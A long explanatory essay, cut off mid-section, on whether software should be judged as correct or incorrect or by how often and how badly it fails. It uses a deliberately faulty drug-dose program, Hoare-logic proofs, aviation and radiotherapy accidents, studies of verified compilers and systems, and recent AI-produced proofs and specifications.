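# Judging software that sometimes fails: correctness as a yes-or-no property and the cost of failures

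## What it means for a program to be correct, to be faulty and to fail

In computer science, a program is correct if it does what its specification requires for every input it may receive, so a single exception makes it incorrect. A large body of theory is built on this yes-or-no property, as is formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. People who license reactors or certify aircraft tend to require instead that failures of a given severity be rarer than a stated limit. The difference matters because hardly any of the software people use every day is correct in the strict sense. According to Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, most practitioners would accept that well-known products, from telephone exchanges to word processors, have a negligible chance of being free of defects.

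### A program that turns weight into a dose

Suppose a hospital gives a (made-up) drug at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, with a ceiling of 800 milligrams however heavy the patient. A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do for each input it may receive. Here it is short: for any weight from 3 to 200 kilograms, return ten times the weight or 800, whichever is smaller. A programmer writes this:

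```
dose(weight):
    if weight > 100:   return 800
    otherwise:         return 10 * weight
```

The 100 should have been 80. A patient of 70 kilograms gets 700 milligrams and a patient of 120 kilograms gets 800, and both doses are right. A patient of 95 kilograms gets 950 milligrams, which is 150 milligrams too much. The program is therefore incorrect, and it would still be incorrect if 95 were the only weight it got wrong.

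The mistaken 100 is a *fault*, a defect in a program that causes a failure on at least one demand. A *failure* is an event in which the running program does not deliver what was required of it, as when a nurse enters 95 on Tuesday morning and reads 950 off the screen. The fault has been in the program since the programmer typed it, but the failure happens at a particular moment, and only if a patient in that weight range comes in. Between the two, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, place the *error*, a wrong state inside a system that may or may not reach the outside. If the infusion pump that receives the number reduces anything above 800 to 800, the 950 remains an error inside the larger system and does not affect the patient.

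Each dose calculation is a *demand*, an occasion when someone or something calls on the program to act. Analysts have some freedom in deciding what counts as one demand. For avionics software, Bertolino and Strigini count a whole flight as one demand. For an industrial plant's emergency shutdown system, they count each episode in which the plant reaches a state that should trigger a shutdown.

The *operational profile* is how often each kind of demand occurs in real use. The *probability of failure per demand* is the chance that the program fails on a demand drawn at random from that profile. Suppose the program fails only for patients who weigh more than 80 kilograms and no more than 100. If one patient in five on an adult ward is in that range, and one in a thousand on a children's ward, the probability of failure per demand is 0.2 on the adult ward and 0.001 on the children's ward. The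 same code is 200 times more likely to fail on a demand from the adult ward. This is why Littlewood (2000) warns in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people who speak of the reliability of a software product really mean its reliability in a particular environment.

*Severity* is how bad the consequence of a failure is. At 81 kilograms the faulty program gives 10 milligrams too many, and probably nobody notices. At 100 kilograms it exceeds the ceiling by a quarter, which could do real harm if the drug has a narrow safety margin. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit.

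### Correct and fault-free

If the programmer changes the 100 to 80, the program meets its specification for every weight from 3 to 200 kilograms, so it is correct. But suppose newborns clear this drug slowly and should get only 5 milligrams per kilogram, and whoever wrote the specification forgot them. The program then follows its specification and gives a 3-kilogram baby 30 milligrams instead of 15. This is a failure under the definition in Avižienis and colleagues, by which a service can fail either because it departs from the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

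Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe real examples from aviation. An Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its ground spoilers and reverse thrust came on late because a requirement allowed them only after both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Daniels and Tudor write, the flight control software implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements led to full nose-down trim after a sensor failed.

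A program is *correct* if it meets its written specification on every permitted input, and *fault-free* if it cannot fail on any demand. Authors do not use these terms consistently. Bertolino and Strigini call a program "correct" when it executes correctly for every possible demand, which is fault-free in the sense used here. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, uses "perfect" for software that will never fail however long it runs. He distinguishes this from "correct" because perfection includes a judgement that the requirements are the right ones.

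Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, narrow the meaning of perfection further by counting only critical failures against it, because detailed requirements include much that does not affect safety. By this definition, a dose program that displays the right number in the wrong typeface is perfect even though it is incorrect. Textbooks also differ on what correctness means. Wilson (2009), in *Quality Matters*, compares Bertrand Meyer's definition, in which correctness is relative to a specification, with Steve McConnell's, in which it is a matter of degree and also covers defects in the specification itself. Wilson adds that most software has not been classed as either "correct" or "defective", because nobody has established which it is.

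### Reliability, robustness and safety

*Reliability* is the probability that a program delivers the service people require of it over a given amount of use. An incorrect program can be very reliable. In the newsgroup post *correctness vs liability*, Dewar (1997) describes a student with a summer job at a large publisher who found that the program that updated a mailing list of about seven million names lost a few of them every year. The student offered to fix it, but the boss objected furiously that it was one of their most reliable programs and that hundreds of thousands of the names were junk anyway. Dewar guesses that virtually all large reliable programs are incorrect in this way. The repaired dose program, in contrast, is correct but unreliable on a ward for newborns, where it fails on every demand.

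*Robustness*, in Meyer's definition, is the ability to react appropriately to abnormal conditions. A nurse leaves out the decimal point and enters 255 for a child of 25.5 kilograms. The specification covers weights only up to 200, so a correct program may do anything with 255. The repaired program is correct but not robust, because it returns 800 milligrams, more than three times what the child should get. If the original version had an extra line that rejected any weight outside the permitted range and asked for it again, it would be robust but still incorrect, because it would catch this slip and still overdose the patient of 95 kilograms.

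*Safety*, as Bertolino and Strigini treat it, is reliability with only the dangerous failures counted. Suppose one version of a dose-calculation program shows a blank screen on one calculation in five. This is a nuisance, but it hurts nobody as long as there is a printed dose table to use instead. Avižienis and colleagues would call this version fail-safe, meaning that its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A second version that fails only once in a hundred thousand calculations, but then returns ten times the proper dose, is much more reliable but less safe.

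### How a fixed program can have a probability of failure

The dose program contains no chance. Enter 95 a thousand times and it returns 950 a thousand times. Engineers call such failures systematic, to set them apart from the random failure of a physical part, and the label suggests that probability has no business here. Littlewood's answer is that the label describes how a fault turns into a failure once the triggering input is there. When such an input will next arrive is another matter, and that is uncertain. In symbols, the probability of failure per demand is

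p = Σ q(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs x,

where q(x) is the share of demands that bring input x, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Every f(x) is fixed. All the chance is in q, in who happens to walk onto the ward.

There is a second uncertainty because nobody knows f completely for a real program. The reader can see the wrong number in the example, but a hospital that knew of the fault would presumably fix it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, include both uncertainties: people do not know beforehand which circumstances will make the program fail, nor when those circumstances will arise. Rushby uses a coin to separate uncertainty *in* the world from uncertainty *about* it. Even someone who knows a coin's bias exactly cannot predict the next toss, but the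 bias itself can be learned by tossing the coin many times. Similarly, testing can narrow down p but cannot reveal which patient comes next.

A yes-or-no verdict on correctness puts all faulty programs in the same class, although faults vary enormously in how often real use triggers them. Littlewood reproduces a 1984 analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults were triggered so rarely that each would show itself roughly once in 5,000 years. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples of faults that were far more likely to cause failure, both in systems whose builders aimed at very high reliability. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault that would spoil synchronisation in more than one in a hundred start-ups. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. Daniels and Tudor cite that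 accident to show how much harm a small change of operational profile can do, in this case the change from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5.

Hardware differs in kind from software because a part such as a pump bearing wears and then breaks, while corrosion and fatigue don't affect code. *Software Never Fails*, a blog essay on Entropic Thoughts, reserves the word "failure" for the moment when a component goes from working to broken, and concludes that software has no failures, only design errors that are there from the start. This is largely a choice of words, since an event can be a failure in the sense used above even if nothing has broken. The difference does matter in practice, though. A spare pump protects the patient because two pumps seldom break in the same hour, but a second copy of the dose program also returns 950. Small defects also affect hardware and software differently. Wilson observes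 that a bridge with one iron atom replaced by molybdenum is as good as before, whereas one wrong bit in software may do nothing, tint a pixel, or send confidential information to the wrong customer.

### The objection that software reliability is meaningless

Bishop and colleagues recall software experts who claimed, some thirty years earlier, that talking about software's reliability was meaningless because software fails systematically. The objection still has defenders. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, told Littlewood on a mailing list for safety engineers that software either works in its context of use or does not. Daniels and Tudor write that the honest figure for a software component's reliability is either 1 or 0, and they give examples where past success is a poor guide. In one, a program adds one to a counter on each run, and the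 counter returns to zero after 65,535. The program works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run, so its chance of success was never constant. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February starts up on 1 March 2016, runs without failure for 35,040 hours, and fails on 29 February 2020.

"Either 1 or 0" is true of a single known input, such as 95, for which f(95) is 1, but it doesn't tell a hospital what to expect for its next thousand patients. On the counter example, Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that Daniels and Tudor never specify what counts as one trial. If the program clears its memory before each calculation, earlier runs cannot affect later ones. Otherwise, the counter's state helps determine the outcome, and the analyst has to choose a larger unit, perhaps everything from switching on to switching off. Littlewood and Strigini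 (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day case a textbook mistake because the tester failed to sample the dates on which the program would run. As an example of statistical testing that worked, they cite the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. It had to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, and testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

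The replies seem to settle whether a probability of failure is meaningful. Once someone has fixed the demand and the profile, it is as well defined as the chance that a coin lands heads. Daniels and Tudor make a stronger point when they say how hard it is to identify everything in its environment that a program depends on, since a tester who never thought of the date as an input would not have known to sample it. But this makes the probability hard to measure, and it is still well defined. They also accept that a constant probability of failure might suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory between runs, and the dose program is about that simple.

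Suppose one version of a dosing program gives the wrong dose to one adult in five, but is never off by more than a quarter. A second version is right for everyone except patients who weigh exactly 50 kilograms, one in five hundred, to whom it gives ten times the proper dose. Neither version is correct, so a yes-or-no verdict cannot rank them. The second fails a hundred times less often, but few nurses would choose it. Comparing them on one scale requires something like an expected failure cost, which multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and adds the results. People disagree about whether software should be judged this way, by how often and how badly it fails, or by whether it is correct.

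## The case for a yes-or-no verdict, and what a proof leaves out

An engineer who has run a program a million times without a failure knows a good deal about similar inputs, but a proof of correctness also covers inputs nobody has tried. That is the main attraction of a yes-or-no verdict, though its value depends on what the proof establishes.

### Proving the dose program correct

Proofs about programs still build on a notation that the British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). A *Hoare triple* has the form {P} S {Q}. S is a piece of program, P (the *precondition*) is a condition on the values it starts from, and Q (the *postcondition*) is a condition on the values it ends with. The triple is true if every run of S that starts with P true either ends with Q true or never ends. For the repaired dose program, with 80 in place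 of the mistaken 100, the triple is:

```
{ 3 ≤ weight ≤ 200 }
if weight > 80:   dose = 800
otherwise:        dose = 10 * weight
{ dose = min(10 * weight, 800) }
```

Hoare's rule for an assignment works backwards from the result. The postcondition holds after `dose = 800` if it holds before that line with 800 in place of `dose`. That gives 800 = min(10 × weight, 800), which is true when the weight is at least 80. The program only reaches this line when the weight is above 80, so this branch is correct. In the other branch, the same substitution gives 10 × weight = min(10 × weight, 800), which is true when the weight is at most 80, and the program only takes this branch in that case. Both branches lead to the postcondition, so the whole program does too. The proof covers every weight, including ones a tester might not try, such as 71.3 or 199.99 kilograms.

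This method cannot prove the original program correct. The program runs `dose = 10 * weight` for every weight up to 100, but the proof requires a weight of at most 80. The proof therefore fails for weights above 80 and up to 100, which are exactly the weights the program gets wrong.

A loop takes one more idea, because nobody knows beforehand how many times it will go round. This one adds up the n doses a patient received in a day:

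```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + dose[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Whoever writes the proof has to find a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true when the loop starts and still true after every pass. Here, the invariant is that `total` is the sum of the first i doses and i is no more than n. At the start, i and `total` are both 0, and the sum of no doses is 0. Each pass adds the next dose and raises i by one, so the statement stays true. The loop stops when i reaches n, and at that point `total` is the sum of all n doses. The argument is the same for any number of doses. A separate argument shows that the loop stops, because i goes up by one on each pass and n doesn't change.

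Theorems about real software take the same form. De Moura, who created the proof language Lean, presents one about zlib, a widely used compression library that an AI model translated into Lean. The precondition is that the data are smaller than one gibibyte, and the postcondition is that compressing them at any level and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

### Why a proof can be worth more than a good record

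In the formula p = Σ q(x) · f(x), a proof shows that f(x) is 0 for every input that meets the precondition. The probability of failure per demand is then 0 whatever the operational profile q, so the hospital does not have to find out how many of its patients weigh 95 kilograms. Testing cannot rule out failures on untested inputs. Jackson (2009) points out in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that software is not continuous, so a success on one input is no evidence about a similar one.

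A yes-or-no verdict matters most when someone wants the program to fail. The probability of each input, q, describes ordinary use, in which inputs arrive without regard to the program's faults, but an attacker chooses the input. If any input within reach makes the program do harm, the attacker can send it every time, so q is 1 for that input and 0 for all others. The probability of failure is then 1, even if ordinary use would have triggered the fault once in 5,000 years. If no such input exists, the probability is 0. Whether the program can fail under attack is therefore a yes-or-no question, and a proof can answer it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) states that a proof rules out every attack that would violate the properties it covers.

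The weak premise is that the attacker will find the input that triggers the fault. Cryptographers accept that someone could guess a 128-bit key on the first try, because the chance is tiny and no known search does much better than luck. A fault that only one input in 2¹²⁸ triggers would be about as safe, if nothing in the code pointed to it. But ordinary faults are much easier to find, and finding them is getting easier. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can now find and exploit bugs easily. The choice of which property to prove also matters. Jackson observes that many attacks succeed through functions that nobody had thought of as security-related, so a proof about the password check alone would not stop them.

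Proofs also let engineers build large systems out of parts. By another of Hoare's rules, if {P} A {R} and {R} B {Q} are both true, then so is {P} A; B {Q}, where A; B means running A and then B. If the dose program guarantees a dose of at most 800 milligrams, and the pump's program works for any dose of at most 800 milligrams, the two work together and nobody has to redo either proof. Failure probabilities are harder to combine, because the outputs of one program determine the operational profile of the next. An engineer who measured the pump's failure rate on one mix of doses would have to measure it again for another. But Hoare's rule assumes that R includes everything B relies on. If R is only "a number no greater than 800", and the pump's program treats the number as micrograms, both proofs hold and the patient gets a thousandth of the intended dose.

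Someone who tolerates a fault because it is rare is relying on the present operational profile, which can change even if nobody touches the code. A children's hospital might reasonably accept the faulty dose program at one failure per thousand demands. If it opens a ward for older teenagers five years later, the profile changes, and whoever accepted the fault may have left by then. Jackson expects this kind of change, since users take software into combinations of states that its developers never tested and perhaps never considered.

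A proof still applies when the permitted inputs become more or less frequent, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the precondition. Such an input caused the Ariane 5 accident. The guidance software converted a measurement into a 16-bit whole number, which was safe on Ariane 4 because the value could never grow too large to fit on that rocket's flight path. A proof for Ariane 4 would have had that limit in its precondition, and Ariane 5 exceeded it within a minute of launch. Still, a written precondition would have given the engineers who reused the software something to check.

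All these arguments apply to a single property as well as to a whole specification. An attacker gains nothing when a dose appears in the wrong typeface, and a hospital can require a proof that no dose exceeds 800 milligrams while tolerating any number of smaller faults.

### Bertrand Meyer's two kinds of program

Writing about AI-generated programs in *AI for software engineering*, Bertrand Meyer (2025) makes the much broader claim that there are essentially just two kinds of program, "a program that works ...". Meyer designed Eiffel, a programming language in which preconditions and postconditions are part of the code. He argues that developers do not ship until they have fixed every critical bug, because the risks are too high. Language models produce the most likely answer, which may be good enough for a translation. But a large system has many modules, and Meyer borrows Dijkstra's warning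 that small chances of error multiply across them. He therefore wants AI to propose the code and a verifier to prove it correct.

Meyer limits the claim by sorting software into three classes. *Acute* systems may cause a catastrophe if they malfunction. *Business* systems are the large body of enterprise software, which has to work even though the consequences of failure are less serious. *Casual* programs include scripts for a website or for planning a dance club. The nearly all-or-nothing rule applies to acute and business software. A casual program can deviate a good deal from what its author intended. For example, if a demonstration crashes on some inputs, the entrepreneur can avoid those inputs when showing it to investors.

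Meyer also grants that programs ship with features that do not quite work as they should. The publisher's program that lost a few names a year out of seven million was incorrect, but by his test it worked. His test therefore separates programs with critical bugs from programs without them, and somebody has to decide how bad each failure would be. His abstract says that programs are useful only if they are correct "or very close to correct", and closeness is a matter of degree. He defends a yes-or-no decision about whether to ship, which people can make on graded evidence.

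Meyer's clearest exception is medical analysis. He writes that a tool for this work can be acceptable if it gives the right result most of the time, because the best human experts also produce false positives and false negatives. If the tool is wrong less often than they are, it is the better choice. He is thinking of image analysis, such as software that reads mammograms, where no formula defines the right answer and the alternative is a fallible expert. A dose calculator is also medical software, but it has a formula and the alternative is a printed table, so Meyer would presumably put it among the acute systems. At one point he applies the same comparison to code, saying that AI is useful if it makes fewer mistakes than a programmer would. He worries more about programs that look right but aren't, because they lead a programmer through one failed repair after another.

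### Correct relative to what?

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. The station was picking up its own radar signals reflected from the rising moon.

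In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) sees no reason to think a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm. Designers build a program around a model of the world that includes only some details. In one of his examples, a drug therapy system might treat absorption as proportional to the patient's weight and would ignore the patient's taste in music. The designers then write both the specification and the program in terms of this model. A proof compares the program with the specification but doesn't check the model against the world, and the model at Thule left out the moon. Smith thinks computer scientists should say that such proofs establish "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness", which he finds "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

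In his example, the specification requires a program to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds a requirement that neither number be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. The zlib theorem has a similar gap, because a compressor that left every file at full size would satisfy it as long as the decompressor returned the original file.

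Writing a better specification is harder than it sounds. *(Programs), Proofs and Refutations (and Tests and Mutants)* (Groce, 2024) is set in an imaginary classroom, where one student complains that a proof only shifts trust from the program to the specification. Another replies that the specification may be much simpler. For example, binary search, a fast but fiddly way to find a value in a sorted list, should behave just like checking each item in order. A third student notices that the two methods can give different positions when the list contains duplicates. The first student asks what specification anyone would write for an operating system if one for binary search can go wrong this easily.

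This gap has harmed patients. At the national cancer institute in Panama City, staff used planning software to calculate how long a radiotherapy beam should stay on. Metal blocks shielded healthy tissue from the beam, and the software let staff enter up to four of them. In 2000 the doctors wanted a fifth. Staff found that the software would accept several blocks if they traced them all as one outline, which nobody had provided for. For some ways of tracing the outline, the software calculated treatment times about twice as long as they should have been, and it gave no warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation in 2001 found that 28 patients had received overdoses. Eight of them had already died, and the investigators concluded that the radiation had probably caused five of those deaths.

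Jackson blames poorly engineered software, and adds that the American regulator had certified the machine. A proof might have made no difference. If the precondition had been "up to four blocks, each with its own outline", a program could have met its specification and still done anything at all with the merged outline. The patients needed a check that rejected every entry outside the precondition. But anyone trying to prove a program correct has to write down the precondition, which at least gives someone a chance to ask what happens outside it. Smith sees a similar benefit in proofs, because attempting one often reveals bugs that the finished proof would not.

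Jackson's remedy is to state the critical property in terms of the physical world. For radiotherapy, the property is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose, which demands more than code that computes the beam settings correctly. In his simplified account of the Warsaw overrun, the requirement used turning wheels as the sign of a landing, but the wheels slid on the wet runway. If the requirement had been about the aircraft being on the ground, somebody might have questioned that assumption. The remedy seems sound, but it relies on somebody thinking of conditions such as a wet runway.

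The objection also applies to laboratory testing, since a tester needs a specification to tell a right answer from a wrong one and can miss the newborns as easily as a prover can. Real use can reveal failures that the specification missed, because an overdosed patient counts as a failure whether or not anyone foresaw the data entry. Smith notes that people usually accept programs because they have worked reliably for some time in the place where they will be used. He regards a correctness proof as insurance on top of that experience. But gaining the experience exposes people to the failures first, which is why he cannot offer the same reassurance about missile defence.

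### Proofs about programs and the machines that run them

Even with a perfect specification, a proof is about mathematical objects, not the physical machine a nurse uses. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that mathematical proof yields certainty only about abstract things such as algorithms. A running program is a physical process, he argued, and only observation can show that a given machine behaves like the abstract one in the proof, so no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs. The paper drew furious replies from computer scientists.

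The proof of the loop that adds up doses treated `total` as a number that can grow without limit, but on a computer that stores it in 16 bits, it may wrap round to a negative number after 32,767. In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported that a standard binary search, proved correct in a well-known textbook, failed on very large lists because the sum of two positions exceeded the limit on the machine's whole numbers.

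Fetzer's conclusion is true, but it is less damaging than he thought. All engineering calculations depend on some observed facts about materials, and they are still useful for designing bridges. The practical question is how much of a system lies outside the proof and how often those parts go wrong, and two studies give counts.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose author had proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. Six of the bugs they found in it silently produced wrong code and were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover. Two more problems arose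 because the formal model of the processor lacked a limit on the size of a number. CompCert's author then extended the proof. The new version was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that run across several computers and that their designers had proved correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in the thin layer of unproved code that connected the proved part to the operating system and the network. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the designers had proved correct.

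In both studies, the proved code held up very well and the bugs were at its boundaries. This is good evidence that proofs work, but it gives little support for calling a whole system "verified", since users depend on the boundaries too. It also qualifies the argument about combining parts, because real parts meet at these boundaries, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs.

More recently, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers the finished machine code of a complete program running under Linux on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that this removes one source of error but considers what remains huge, since people still have to trust a formal description of the processor and another of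 how Linux behaves. Keles would like to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people say which properties of which program they have proved. Keles thinks CompCert and the seL4 operating-system kernel, though even they had bugs, earned the looser label through long peer review and years in which others built on them.

### The fall in the price of proof

For decades the usual objection to requiring proofs was that they took too much work. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the makers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, reports that the proofs for CompCert take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to reduce this work because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof, so it does no harm if a language model writes nonsense along the way.

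In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks. The journalist Tom Smith, in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), puts the proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles puts them at a billion. Developers already had *fuzz tests* for these libraries, which feed a program many random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned the tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that for any input under 64 megabytes the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

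This is a real advance in what a proof can cover, and the property is right for security, since attackers often get in through memory errors. But it is narrow. The faulty dose program would easily pass such a proof, because it never crashes and 950 is a well-formed number. EconoTimes adds that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, and that they assume a model of a RISC-V processor, a design much less common in everyday computers than x86.

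Other projects have proved more demanding properties of software in wide use:

| Software | What the proof covers | Effort or size |
|---|---|---|
| libsignal, the reference code for the Signal messaging protocol | secrecy and authentication, for the unmodified machine code | 6.5 million lines of proof, resting on 26,000 lines that people have to trust |
| A production cryptographic library | full agreement with its specification, for the portable version of the code | 11.4 hours and $466.99 in model fees |
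| Parts of liblzma, a compression library | memory safety of the decoder | 1,595 AI sessions over 70 days |

The figures for Signal come from Chaudhuri and colleagues, those for the cryptographic library from *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), and those for liblzma from *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026). The liblzma work also found places where the source code does arithmetic on null pointers, which the C language leaves undefined. Smith had this kind of discovery in mind in 1985.

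Large companies now ship software with proofs of this sort. Reinhardt reports that Apple has published proofs for two encryption algorithms in a library that runs on 2.5 billion active devices. Microsoft is verifying parts of its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, though its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* still calls testing and auditing essential. Cryptography suits proof unusually well because public standards define what the code must compute and a single error can undo the security of the whole system. These cases are still weak evidence that proved software fails less in use, because most of the proofs are only months old.

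### When a machine writes the specification too

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Meyer suggests handing those to AI as well, with human insight to guide the process, although he warns that AI can hallucinate in a specification just as it does in code.

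Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how well this works. They took 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. For each program, they gave a language model the code and its requirement in plain English, and asked for a formal specification without revealing whether the code was right. An automatic verifier then tried to prove that the code met the specification. If the code is wrong and the specification is faithful, the proof fails.

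Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that the verifier could read and that matched the requirement, with the three models in the study ranging from 24 per cent for DeepSeek-v4-pro to 26 per cent for GPT-5.5. Most of the other specifications did no direct harm, because the proof failed anyway or the verifier could not read them. The dangerous ones let the wrong program pass, which happened for 4 per cent of the wrong programs with GPT-5.5 and 9 per cent with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. More than half of these specifications had copied the program's mistake. For the faulty dose program, such a specification would read "800 above 100 kilograms, otherwise ten times the weight". The program would meet it and still give a patient of 95 kilograms 950 milligrams.

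Copying the code into the specification also makes proofs easier, which encourages copying. One contest problem defined a growing diamond of cells step by step, and a correct program computed the number of cells with a single formula. Given both the requirement and the code, GPT-5.5 wrote the step-by-step definition into the specification, and the verifier could not complete the proof. Given only the code, it copied the formula, and the verifier completed the proof at once. Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications using the verifier's feedback. Across the three models, this raised the share of successes on wrong programs from 25 to 29 per cent, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revisions than without.

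These figures probably understate what AI can do now, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and newer models have since appeared. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, describes a much more favourable evaluation in which Claude, working as an agent, wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of problems, or 81.3 per cent by a stricter score. The tasks were different, though, and a model shown a wrong program may be misled by it in a way that a model working from the requirement alone is not. The gap between the two scores still shows how hard it is to say whether a specification is right. A checker can settle whether a proof is valid, but somebody has to compare a specification with what people need.

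The projects with the most convincing results keep people in charge of that comparison. In the liblzma work, people kept authority over the models and function contracts, and AI agents only built the proofs. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if it establishes a specification that people have approved. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* warns that when an agent writes both the specifications and the proofs, the verifier's acceptance alone does not show that the intended claim was proved. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software written by AI agents, adds three weaker checks to the proof: test cases with known answers, trials against independently written programs, and measurements of whether running times leak secrets. These checks catch defects that the proof misses, and the paper concludes that no single check is enough.

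If a hospital can state a property of its dose program in a line, such as that no dose exceeds 800 milligrams, and a proof now costs only a few hundred dollars, there seems little reason to settle for evidence that larger doses are rare. But knowing what to prove has not become easier as fast as proofs have become cheaper. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, for which engineers can write exact requirements, and a user interface to the seat, for which there are only guidelines and tastes. Software that reads medical images is even harder to specify, because the right answer is a fact about the patient that nobody can write as a formula over pixels.

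## The argument for grading programs by their failures

A hospital that needs software rarely gets to choose between a correct program and a faulty one. Usually every program on offer has faults, and the word "incorrect" fits them all. The case for grading programs by their failures starts from this situation:

1. Most large programs in use contain faults.
2. Faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures.
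3. Failures differ enormously in how much harm they do.
4. The real choice is between imperfect options, and one of them is to do without the program.
5. So a verdict that puts all faulty programs in one class cannot guide the choice.

Cook (2008) makes much the same argument about cereal in *Bugs in food and software*. The price of a box goes to infinity as the acceptable chance of finding an insect part in it goes to zero, so the useful questions are how likely a customer is to find one and how bad that would be.

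### Faults in most large programs

Tony Hoare, whose 1969 logic still underlies proofs about programs, later asked why software worked so well without them. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) reported crude estimates of between one and ten errors per thousand lines of professionally written code at delivery. Careful firms do better, and the lowest rates known to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, were those of the company Praxis. It measured 0.22 defects per thousand lines in a system that advises on landing helicopters on ships, and 0.04 in a smart-card project. The two systems had 27,000 and 100,000 lines, so they still contained about six and four defects respectively.

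Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, list "software failures are unavoidable" among the myths of their profession. Their best counterexample is the software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, which had 63,000 lines, millions of users and no reported failures in more than six years. This shows that a program of some size can come close to being fault-free, though it doesn't prove that this one was. The example is still consistent with the premise that most programs have faults. Proofs have recently become easier to produce, which may weaken that premise in time, but so far most of them cover only single properties.

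### How often each fault causes a failure

The best evidence on this point is old. Edward Adams of IBM examined the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years, traced each failure to its origin, and published the results in 1984. Cobb and Mills give his figures, averaged here over the nine products:

| Average wait before one user meets the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
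|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The percentages in the last column come from dividing each class's share of the faults by its average wait, which gives its relative rate of failure, and scaling the eight results to add up to 100. A fault in the bottom row causes failures about 3,000 times as often as one in the top row. The two classes whose faults cause failures most often make up only 1.4 per cent of the faults but cause 53.7 per cent of the failures a typical user sees, while the two whose faults cause them least often make up 61.6 per cent of the faults and cause 2.9 per cent of the failures.

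The two columns are easy to confuse. Ladkin states that a third of the reports concerned very rare faults and concludes that testing will miss the causes of about a third of failures. But by these figures, those faults cause less than 1 per cent of failures.

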